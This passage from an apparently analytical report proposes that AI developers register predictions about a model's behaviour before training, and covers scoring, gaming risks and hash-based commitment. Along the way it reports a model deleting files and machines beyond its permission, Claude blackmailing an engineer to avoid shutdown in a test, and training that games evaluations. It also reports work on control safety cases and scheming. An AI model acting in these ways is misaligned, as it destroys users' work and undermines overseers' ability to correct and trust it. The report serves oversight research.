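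Hullman concluded that researchers should preregister if they find it helpful, but should not expect it to turn weak work into solid science. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed in a comment, and added that preregistration can help indirectly by making it harder to get impressive results from a sloppy study.

### Registration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have much less experience with registration. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that tried something close to registered reports. Researchers submitted a hypothesis and a plan for experiments, without results. If reviewers accepted the proposal, the researchers ran the experiments and could publish the results whether or not they supported the hypothesis. The workshops showed that the format is workable, but they had no comparison group, so they provide little evidence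 about whether it changed anyone's conclusions.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-stage protocol for researchers who build models to predict outcomes such as illness or survival. Before training, researchers write down the question, the data, the outcome, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare their model with. After training, but before using the final test data, they record which model they chose and how they trained it.

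The first stage matters because the choice of measure can greatly change a result, and a researcher who had seen the results for several measures would be tempted to publish the most impressive one. In one study that Hofman and colleagues describe, researchers tried to predict how widely social media posts would spread. A model could be right nearly 100% of the time about whether a post would get at least 10 reposts, mainly because few posts get that many. But it explained only about 35% of the variation in how many reposts each post got.

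Hofman and colleagues also interviewed machine learning researchers who tried the template on a sample problem. Several might have overestimated how well their models worked if they had not followed the template. This evidence is useful but limited because no comparison group worked without it.

The most complete example so far is *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), a study of how small language models gain and lose grammatical rules during pretraining. After "Sue cried because", a model should predict "she", although "he" is more common in the data overall. In one run, the model got 94% of such items right by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500, even though the evidence for the rule was still in the data.

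Li and Sreedhar committed their predictions and scoring thresholds to version control, which keeps a dated history of every change, before they looked at the relevant data. They list all 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored because the measurement failed a validity check also set in advance. In one experiment, they predicted that a rule would survive with at least 80% accuracy in two of three runs. The runs ended at 76%, 69% and 55%, and they recorded a failure. Elsewhere, they refused to count a result that would have agreed with their prediction, because the experiment had damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone.

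Li and Sreedhar correctly predicted that reversing the evidence for a rule in the training data would destroy the rule, but wrongly predicted that adding evidence back would restore it. They had also registered a theory about how much evidence a rule needs, and it failed both of its tests. The direction of an effect was easier to predict than its size, as seems to be true for values. Without registered predictions, a paper could have reported the successes and left out the failed theory, and readers would not have known.

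This was a study of grammar in models with 11.5 million parameters, each trained in about half an hour. The authors kept the records themselves instead of using an independent registry. The study shows that researchers can keep an honest list of predictions about training, but a company with a product to sell has stronger reasons to leave out failed predictions.

### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries use another kind of advance commitment, called a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give beginners much help with serious cyberattacks. It might argue that such attacks require certain skills, and that a model that fails simplified tests of those skills could not carry out a real attack. The evidence would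 be the test results and signs that the testers got the best performance they could from the model. A reviewer could accept the test results but reject the argument, for example because an attacker could combine the model with other tools.

A scientific registration commits researchers to a test and usually leaves the result open, whereas a safety case argues for a particular answer. This makes a safety case more useful for deciding whether to proceed, but also more vulnerable to wishful thinking.

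#### Nuclear plants

Under the traditional US procedure for licensing a nuclear plant, a company needs a permit to build the plant and a license to run it. To get the construction permit, it must submit a preliminary safety analysis report that describes the planned design and how the plant should behave in normal operation and in accidents. Before operating the plant, it must submit a final report on what it built. Britain also expects a safety report before construction, followed by further reports before the plant starts up.

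If a safety feature still needs research, the company must identify it in the preliminary report and describe a program for settling the question. The regulator can still allow construction if it has reasonable assurance that the company will have the answer by the time the plant is finished.

A newer US procedure combines the two licenses and is even closer to registration. Before the main construction begins, the license lists the required inspections, tests and analyses, and the criteria the plant must meet. The company cannot load fuel until the regulator finds that the plant has met those criteria. The regulator made this finding for a new reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2022, ten years after issuing the license.

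Nuclear engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior from well-understood physics, whereas AI developers can so far predict little about a model's values beyond which ones are likely to strengthen or weaken. A pretraining safety case for a frontier model would therefore consist largely of open questions. The nuclear procedure allows open questions if the applicant says how and when it will answer them. That requirement is more realistic than Barnett and Thiergart's demand that developers justify every important assumption or stop.

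#### The Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published the *Nimrod Review* in 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it identified open and 30% unclassified, but the project went ahead as though the work was essentially complete.

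The safety case was one of several causes. The design flaws were decades old, and Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganization at the Ministry of Defence. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, clearer and focused on risk, and suggested calling them "risk cases". In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson went further, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them, and should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

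AI developers could make the same mistake. A company that has released several models without a disaster may treat the next assessment as a formality, especially if it has already announced a launch date. Registering numerical predictions might help, but a company could choose predictions that are easy to get right to support a conclusion it had already reached.

#### Safety cases for AI

Researchers began to adapt safety cases to frontier AI in earnest in 2024. Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer might make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or that developers can defer to a credible AI adviser that judges it safe. Later that year, researchers including staff of the UK AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model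 lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Others sketched how a developer might use evaluations to argue that a model is not scheming. In January 2025, Korbak and colleagues outlined a safety case, based on controls, for a model used inside an AI company.

These were templates and sketches, not cases that a company relied on. Anthropic came closer in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or other people's. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible, and published the report months after releasing the model. Its 2026 reassessment of misalignment risk also covered models it had already trained.

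None of these appears to have started as a case written before its model was trained. They are like the final report in nuclear licensing, but with no preliminary report before it. Developers already do some of the preliminary work. For example, OpenAI tightened security because Astra might reach the company's Critical level. But outsiders cannot learn from such a precaution what the company expects the finished model to value, or which questions it still has to answer.

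### What carries over to a few models a year

The statistics from medicine and psychology are of little use for judging a single company. Kaplan and Irvin needed 55 trials to see a change, and a developer that trains three frontier models a year would need about 18 years to train that many. A developer can put dozens of predictions in each registration, as Li and Sreedhar did, but predictions about one model tend to succeed or fail together. It may therefore take years to find out whether registration has made developers more honest or more careful.

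Frontier models are few enough that a small outside team could compare every model's registration with its system card. Medical journals, by contrast, publish so many trials that most registry entries probably never get the hours of attention that Goldacre and colleagues gave to 67 of them. The rule that researchers must disclose changes to their plans would also be easy to apply to model registrations.

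Other benefits depend on institutions that AI development lacks. A registered report works because, before anyone knows the result, a journal has promised to publish it. A frontier developer publishes its own work, so it can delay or omit an embarrassing comparison of its predictions with the results. It could promise in advance to publish, or deposit its predictions with an outside registry so that others would at least know they existed. But the medical journals had also made promises, and most did not enforce them when Goldacre's team pointed out the failures.

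Staged licensing suits AI better in one respect, because nuclear regulators designed it for a few huge, expensive projects, so it can be used without a large sample. A developer could copy the first stage on its own by listing, before training, what it expects of the model, what it does not yet know, and which of those questions it must answer before release. It could not, however, create a regulator with the power to keep the finished model switched off if those questions went unanswered.

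## How a registration could be written, scored and protected from gaming

A developer could get credit for registering predictions that hardly any result would contradict, such as "the model will generally respect users' wishes". For a registration to be informative, a stranger must be able to run the test and decide whether each prediction came true without asking the developer what it meant.

### Two formats to borrow from

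Miller's template for registering predictions, which the Center for Open Science provides, is a good starting point, although Miller wrote it for political scientists. Researchers use it to state their theory, their variables, the source of their data, how they will treat missing data and one primary measure of accuracy. They can also add how confident they are and a baseline for comparison, such as a forecast from a rival theory. Miller asks them to make predictions for as many of the theory's cases as they can, so that they don't pick only the easy ones. A developer whose theory of its training applies to honesty, flattery and deleting files should therefore register predictions about all three.

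An optional field covers conflicts of interest, including any influence the researcher has over the variables. A developer's registrations should always include this field because the developer controls the training and usually the test as well, whereas political scientists can rarely change the outcome of an election they are forecasting.

The other format comes from Stanford University's AI Measurement Science group, or AIMS, which accepted entries to a forecasting contest from September 1 to November 30, 2026. According to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, participants submit code that estimates the probability that an AI system answered a question correctly, without running the system on that question. The organizers run the code on up to 1,000 recorded answers that they have never released, and participants cannot choose which systems to predict. A model run with two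 different sets of agent software counts as two systems. The unreleased answers and numerical predictions would suit a registration well, although correct answers from existing systems are easier to define than the values of a future one.

### An invented entry

An entry must state at least the planned training, the behavior, the test, a probability or range, the reasoning, and what would count as failure. The example entry below is invented.

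| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Planned training | Post-train the base model on coding tasks. In a fifth of them, a simulated user edits files while the agent works, and the agent earns a reward for leaving those edits alone. |
| Behavior | The agent deletes or overwrites a file that it did not create, without an instruction or permission that covers that file. |
| Test | 2,000 coding tasks that an outside tester writes after training, with full access to a test computer. The developer sees 100 sample tasks beforehand. A program compares the files before and after each task. |
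| Forecast | 80% chance of a rate between 3% and 10% of tasks. If reinforcement learning runs more than a quarter longer than planned, the range is 4% to 14%. |
| Reasoning | The last model did this in 9% of the sample tasks. The new model should learn to respect users' files in general, but training on long tasks will also make it more persistent. |
| Failure | A rate outside the range. The reasoning also fails if the agent protects edited files but deletes others as often as the last model did. |

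The training in this entry resembles OpenAI's training of GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It then built a test of whether the model preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions.

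The definition of the behavior refers to permission for a particular file because general permission can be ambiguous. During OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user gave the model permission to delete three remote virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

The test specifies full access for a similar reason. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports from users whose files GPT-5.6 Sol deleted, including one whose Mac was almost empty after a cleanup task. In every reported case, the user had given the model full access with no sandbox, the restricted environment that normally limits what an agent can change. A test inside a sandbox might have missed the problem.

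The number of tasks matters too. If the model's true rate is 6%, a test with 2,000 tasks will usually give a result within about one percentage point of that. With 100 tasks, the result could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which is wider than the predicted range.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

A predicted range is of little use if researchers can widen it after seeing the result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives predicted ranges for scores on 12 simple language tasks, such as forming the past tense, averaged over six models. All 12 results were above their predicted ranges, but the researchers labeled only six predictions as falsified. They labeled the other six as partially confirmed, including one with a range of 0 to 0.05 and a result of 0.112. To their credit, they published every number, so readers can check that none of the results fell within its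 range.

Before their final test, Blandfort and Pawar wrote the text they would use for each claim if it failed, which made failures harder to explain away. They ran the test once, and 9 of the 13 outcomes were exactly as they had specified.

A strict criterion can still be a poor test of a theory. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) predicted how few messages AI agents would have to read for their groups to stop settling on wrong answers. The criterion was that the rate of wrong answers would fall below 20% among groups that started with few correct members. The rate never fell below 75%, and Fukushima reported that the prediction had failed. But the groups had talked for only eight rounds, and a simulation showed that they would have missed the criterion at the predicted point even if the theory's assumptions had been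 right.

Developers can catch such mistakes by testing the scoring on made-up results first. Li and Sreedhar did this for their experiments on adding and removing grammatical evidence. They wrote a second scoring program from the registered text alone, and required all 19 of its verdicts on made-up data to match the first program's before they looked at any real results.

### Scoring yes-or-no predictions

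Suppose a developer registers five predictions about its next model, and the results are as follows (all invented):

| Prediction | Stated probability | Came true? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files without permission in under 10% of tasks | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Admits at least 90% of planted mistakes | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Agrees with a user's false claim in under 5% of chats | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
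| Discloses at least 95% of failed searches | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Tries to get around a denied-access message in over 20% of runs | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

Brier score = (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.148

Lower scores are better, and a developer that gave every prediction a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. The confident mistake about flattery accounts for two-thirds of the total. Five predictions are too few to judge the developer's skill well. If the first prediction had also failed, the score would have been 0.308, worse than always giving 0.5.

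The Brier score rewards honesty. If a developer believes that something has probability q but states p, its expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part does not depend on what the developer states, so it can expect the best score only by stating what it believes.

### The last model as a baseline

A forecast that is always 0.5 is very easy to beat. If a behavior appears in 5% of cases, someone who always says 5% will score about 0.048 without knowing anything about the model. Fukushima used this kind of baseline to test how well measurements of single agents predicted their behavior in groups. The predictions scored 0.10 to 0.14, better than the 0.17 to 0.25 from always giving the overall rate.

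For a new model, the fairest simple baseline is "same as the last model". Anyone can make that forecast from the last system card, so a developer must beat it to show that it understands its new training. Suppose the last model would have answered four of the five questions above the same way as the new one, and differed only on failed searches. Suppose also that about 80% of such answers have stayed the same from one model to the next in the past. Someone who gave each old answer an 80% chance of staying the same would score 0.16. The developer's 0.148 is 41% better than always saying 0.5, but less than 8% better than this baseline.

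OpenAI's test of destructive actions shows when the baseline of repeating the previous model's score is easy or hard to beat. OwnYourAI, a website that reproduces the results, lists scores of 66%, 70%, 75%, 76% and 88% for five successive coding models, where higher is better. The baseline would have been off by 4, 5, 1 and 12 percentage points. The 1-point error would have been hard to improve on. But if the developer had registered a forecast of, say, 83 to 92% for the last model, GPT-5.3-Codex, because of its new training, it would have shown that it knew something outsiders did not.

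It would also have been risky to assume that models would keep getting more careful. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although the rates were still low.

A baseline can also be unfairly weak. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a language model forecasting another model's training loss from the early part of a run and a description of the training setup. In one example, its average error was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last loss it was given. But loss normally falls quickly early in training, so repeating the last value was bound to give a large error. A more useful comparison is with the same forecaster given only the early losses. Its error was then 0.58, which suggests that the description of the training setup helped a great deal.

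### Safe, vague and pessimistic predictions

The simplest way to game a registration is to predict what everyone already expects. Scoring predictions against the last-model baseline largely removes the benefit, because the baseline gets those predictions right too.

A developer could instead give a range so wide that it can hardly miss. Statisticians discourage this with the interval score, which adds a penalty for missing to the width of the range. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the result and the nearest end of the range:

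Interval score = width + 10 × distance outside the range

Lower scores are better here as well. If the developer predicts 3 to 10% and the result is 12%, the prediction scores 7 + 10 × 2 = 27. A forecast of 0 to 60% would have contained the result but scored 60.

Exaggerated pessimism is a more awkward problem. Chan warns that one-sided penalties would encourage it. The Brier score avoids this by penalizing overestimates and underestimates alike. A developer that believes there is a 10% chance of bad behavior can expect a score of 0.09 if it reports 10%, but 0.25 if it reports 50% (lower is better).

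However, a developer may care more about avoiding blame than about its score. Chan's remedy of looking for consistent overestimates is easy to apply to predicted rates. If a developer forecasts 12%, 15% and 9% for three kinds of misbehavior and the results are 5%, 6% and 4%, it has overestimated all three, by an average of 7 points. Developers would also have less reason to be pessimistic if release decisions depended on the measured rates and not directly on the forecasts.

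### Training the model to fit

A developer that expects its model to score badly on a test could train it on examples resembling that test. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with a test of whether Claude would do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. With enough carefully written examples, the training reduced misbehavior from 22% to about 1%. But they found that training directly on such scenarios did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures, and made the remaining problems harder to detect. A registered prediction of about 1% would have come true without the model becoming much more trustworthy.

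The best protection is for someone else to write the final test after training, as in the invented entry. Turner's proposal used new prompts for each attempt for much the same reason. Chan suggests describing only some of the tests to the developer, but cautions that withholding the rest should not make even a well-understood model impossible to predict accurately. The 100 sample tasks are a compromise. They show the developer roughly how hard the test will be, but the developer could still train the model on similar tasks.

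This protects the test, but a developer could also adjust the model's real behavior until it falls within the predicted range. That does users no harm if it means the model deletes fewer files, but a developer should not stop improving a model because it has reached the range. The registration should therefore apply to the model at the end of the planned training. The developer can then keep improving the model, adding a new entry for each further round of training.

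### Plans that change midway

Developers often change their training plans for good reasons, such as fixing a problem they discover. Under Miller's template, a prediction counts neither for nor against a theory if the conditions it assumed do not occur. That rule is reasonable for a political scientist who predicted the effect of a law that never passed, but a developer could use it to cancel an embarrassing prediction by making a small change to the training.

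Conditional forecasts, like the second range in the invented entry, cover the changes that a developer can foresee. For unforeseen changes, the developer could add a dated amendment before seeing any results for the behavior in question. Under a useful rule in Miller's template, researchers may revise a predicted outcome only if they also revise the conditions that led to it. The developer should publish the scores for both the original and the amended forecast, along with the number of predictions it withdrew.

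*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) has a good format for such a log. Li and Sreedhar list their registered predictions with the results, then separately list every later change that affected a reported number and the analyses they chose after seeing the data. They also banned adding training runs after reading a verdict, so they could not repeat an experiment until it gave the answer they wanted. The medical trials with switched outcomes showed that keeping a log does not ensure that people follow it, so someone outside the company still has to compare the log with the system card.

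### Trade secrets and lawsuits

A detailed description of planned training could help competitors, so the developer could seal the technical details and publish the behavior, the test and the predicted range. Outsiders could then score a prediction about deleted files without knowing how the model will be trained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) is a small precedent. It published its frozen plans and predictions except for ten files that are being withheld for now, so readers at least know how many files are missing. Sealing makes the reasoning behind a prediction harder to judge, and outsiders would have to trust the developer or an auditor about whether the training matched the plan.

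Legal exposure may worry companies more. If a developer registers a 30% chance that its agent will delete users' files, releases the agent and is then sued by someone who lost a database, the plaintiff's lawyer will quote the 30%. A published warning can already be used this way. Vaughan argues that OpenAI predicted the file deletions in its own system card and that everyone ignored the prediction.

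The best reply is that system cards already contain measured failure rates, which are stronger evidence of what a company knew than a forecast made before training. Anthropic, for example, has reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. A developer that predicted a problem, tested for it and added safeguards might also look more responsible than one that never considered it. But this may not reassure a company's lawyers, since a forecast records concerns even about problems the company never measures. Lawmakers could limit the use of registered forecasts in court, though they would have to avoid protecting companies that foresaw a danger and did nothing.

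### Predictions that end up in the training data

Published predictions can end up in later models' training data. A model trained on many forecasts of AI agents deleting files might become more likely to delete files.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about AI behavior. Without extra documents, the base model chose the misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised this to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The harmful effect did not extend to a second set of scenarios that the documents had not covered. After post-training, the model trained on the extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained without them.

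The amount of text also matters. The extra documents made up about 1% of the training data, or more than 5 billion tokens. A 5,000-word registration would be roughly a millionth of that, although news stories and online arguments about it could add much more.

Other evidence suggests that later training can easily override what a model learns from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about following a charter when assigning ships to trade routes. After fine-tuning on examples where the charter and profit favored the same choice, the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When the researchers changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favor profit, that rate fell to 13%. However, the task was artificial, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training Claude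 on documents about good behavior lasted through reinforcement learning.

So the risk from one registration is probably small, and it is easy to reduce. A developer can filter the registration out of its own training data or keep it sealed until training ends. The exact test questions need more protection than the forecasts, because a model that had read them might recognize the test. Kutasov and colleagues got this protection from timing, by experimenting on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test.

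### Hashes, sealed deposits and publication

A developer that wants to keep a registration secret for a while can publish a cryptographic hash of the registration file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one.

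If the file contained only "between 3% and 10%", a competitor could hash every plausible range until one matched the published hash. George, in *Sealed Predictions*, describes a web app that prevents this by adding a random number to each prediction before hashing it, and revealing the number later. The hash function must also be strong. Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack* explains how someone could use a weak function to publish a hash, wait for the baseball season to end, and then write a "prediction" of the results that matches the hash. There is no known practical attack of this kind on SHA-256, which George uses.

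A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the developer published the hash, but not that the developer wrote the predictions before seeing any results. If the developer kept the hash to itself, as with a date stamp on its own computer, the hash does not prove when the file existed. Fukushima's registration had a hash and a local timestamp but no outside registry, so readers have to trust the date.

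Selective disclosure is a bigger weakness. shabda points out in *Predic-tweet* that a hash does not force people to disclose all their predictions, so they can reveal only the ones that came true. A developer predicting the answers to ten yes-or-no questions could seal a file for each of the 1,024 possible combinations, wait for the results and open only the correct file, which would have a genuine hash.

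George's app makes this harder by opening every prediction automatically on a set date and not letting users delete any. An outside body could do the same for AI developers and publish a numbered list of each company's deposits. But someone has to hold the deposits, and George acknowledges being able to read the sealed predictions early. A body that held several companies' training plans would be an attractive target for thieves, so it might be better if it held the forecasts but only a hash of the technical details.

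| Method | What outsiders can verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated file with a published hash | The file has not changed since the hash appeared | The developer may have other sealed files, or never open this one |
| Sealed deposit with an outside body | The date, the number of deposits and the full contents once opened | Outsiders must trust the body to keep secrets and open every file |
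| Full publication before training | Everything in the registration, before any result exists | Competitors, and later models, can read it too |

Only full publication lets critics object to a vague test before anyone knows the result. Huang and colleagues published their forecasts about other companies' models in full, but they had no training secrets to protect. A frontier developer could publish the behavior, the range and the failure criterion, and deposit the rest.

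The deposit should open on a fixed date even if the developer never releases the model. Otherwise the predictions would stay sealed for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after it did badly in alignment tests. Outsiders may be able to learn the most from those predictions.
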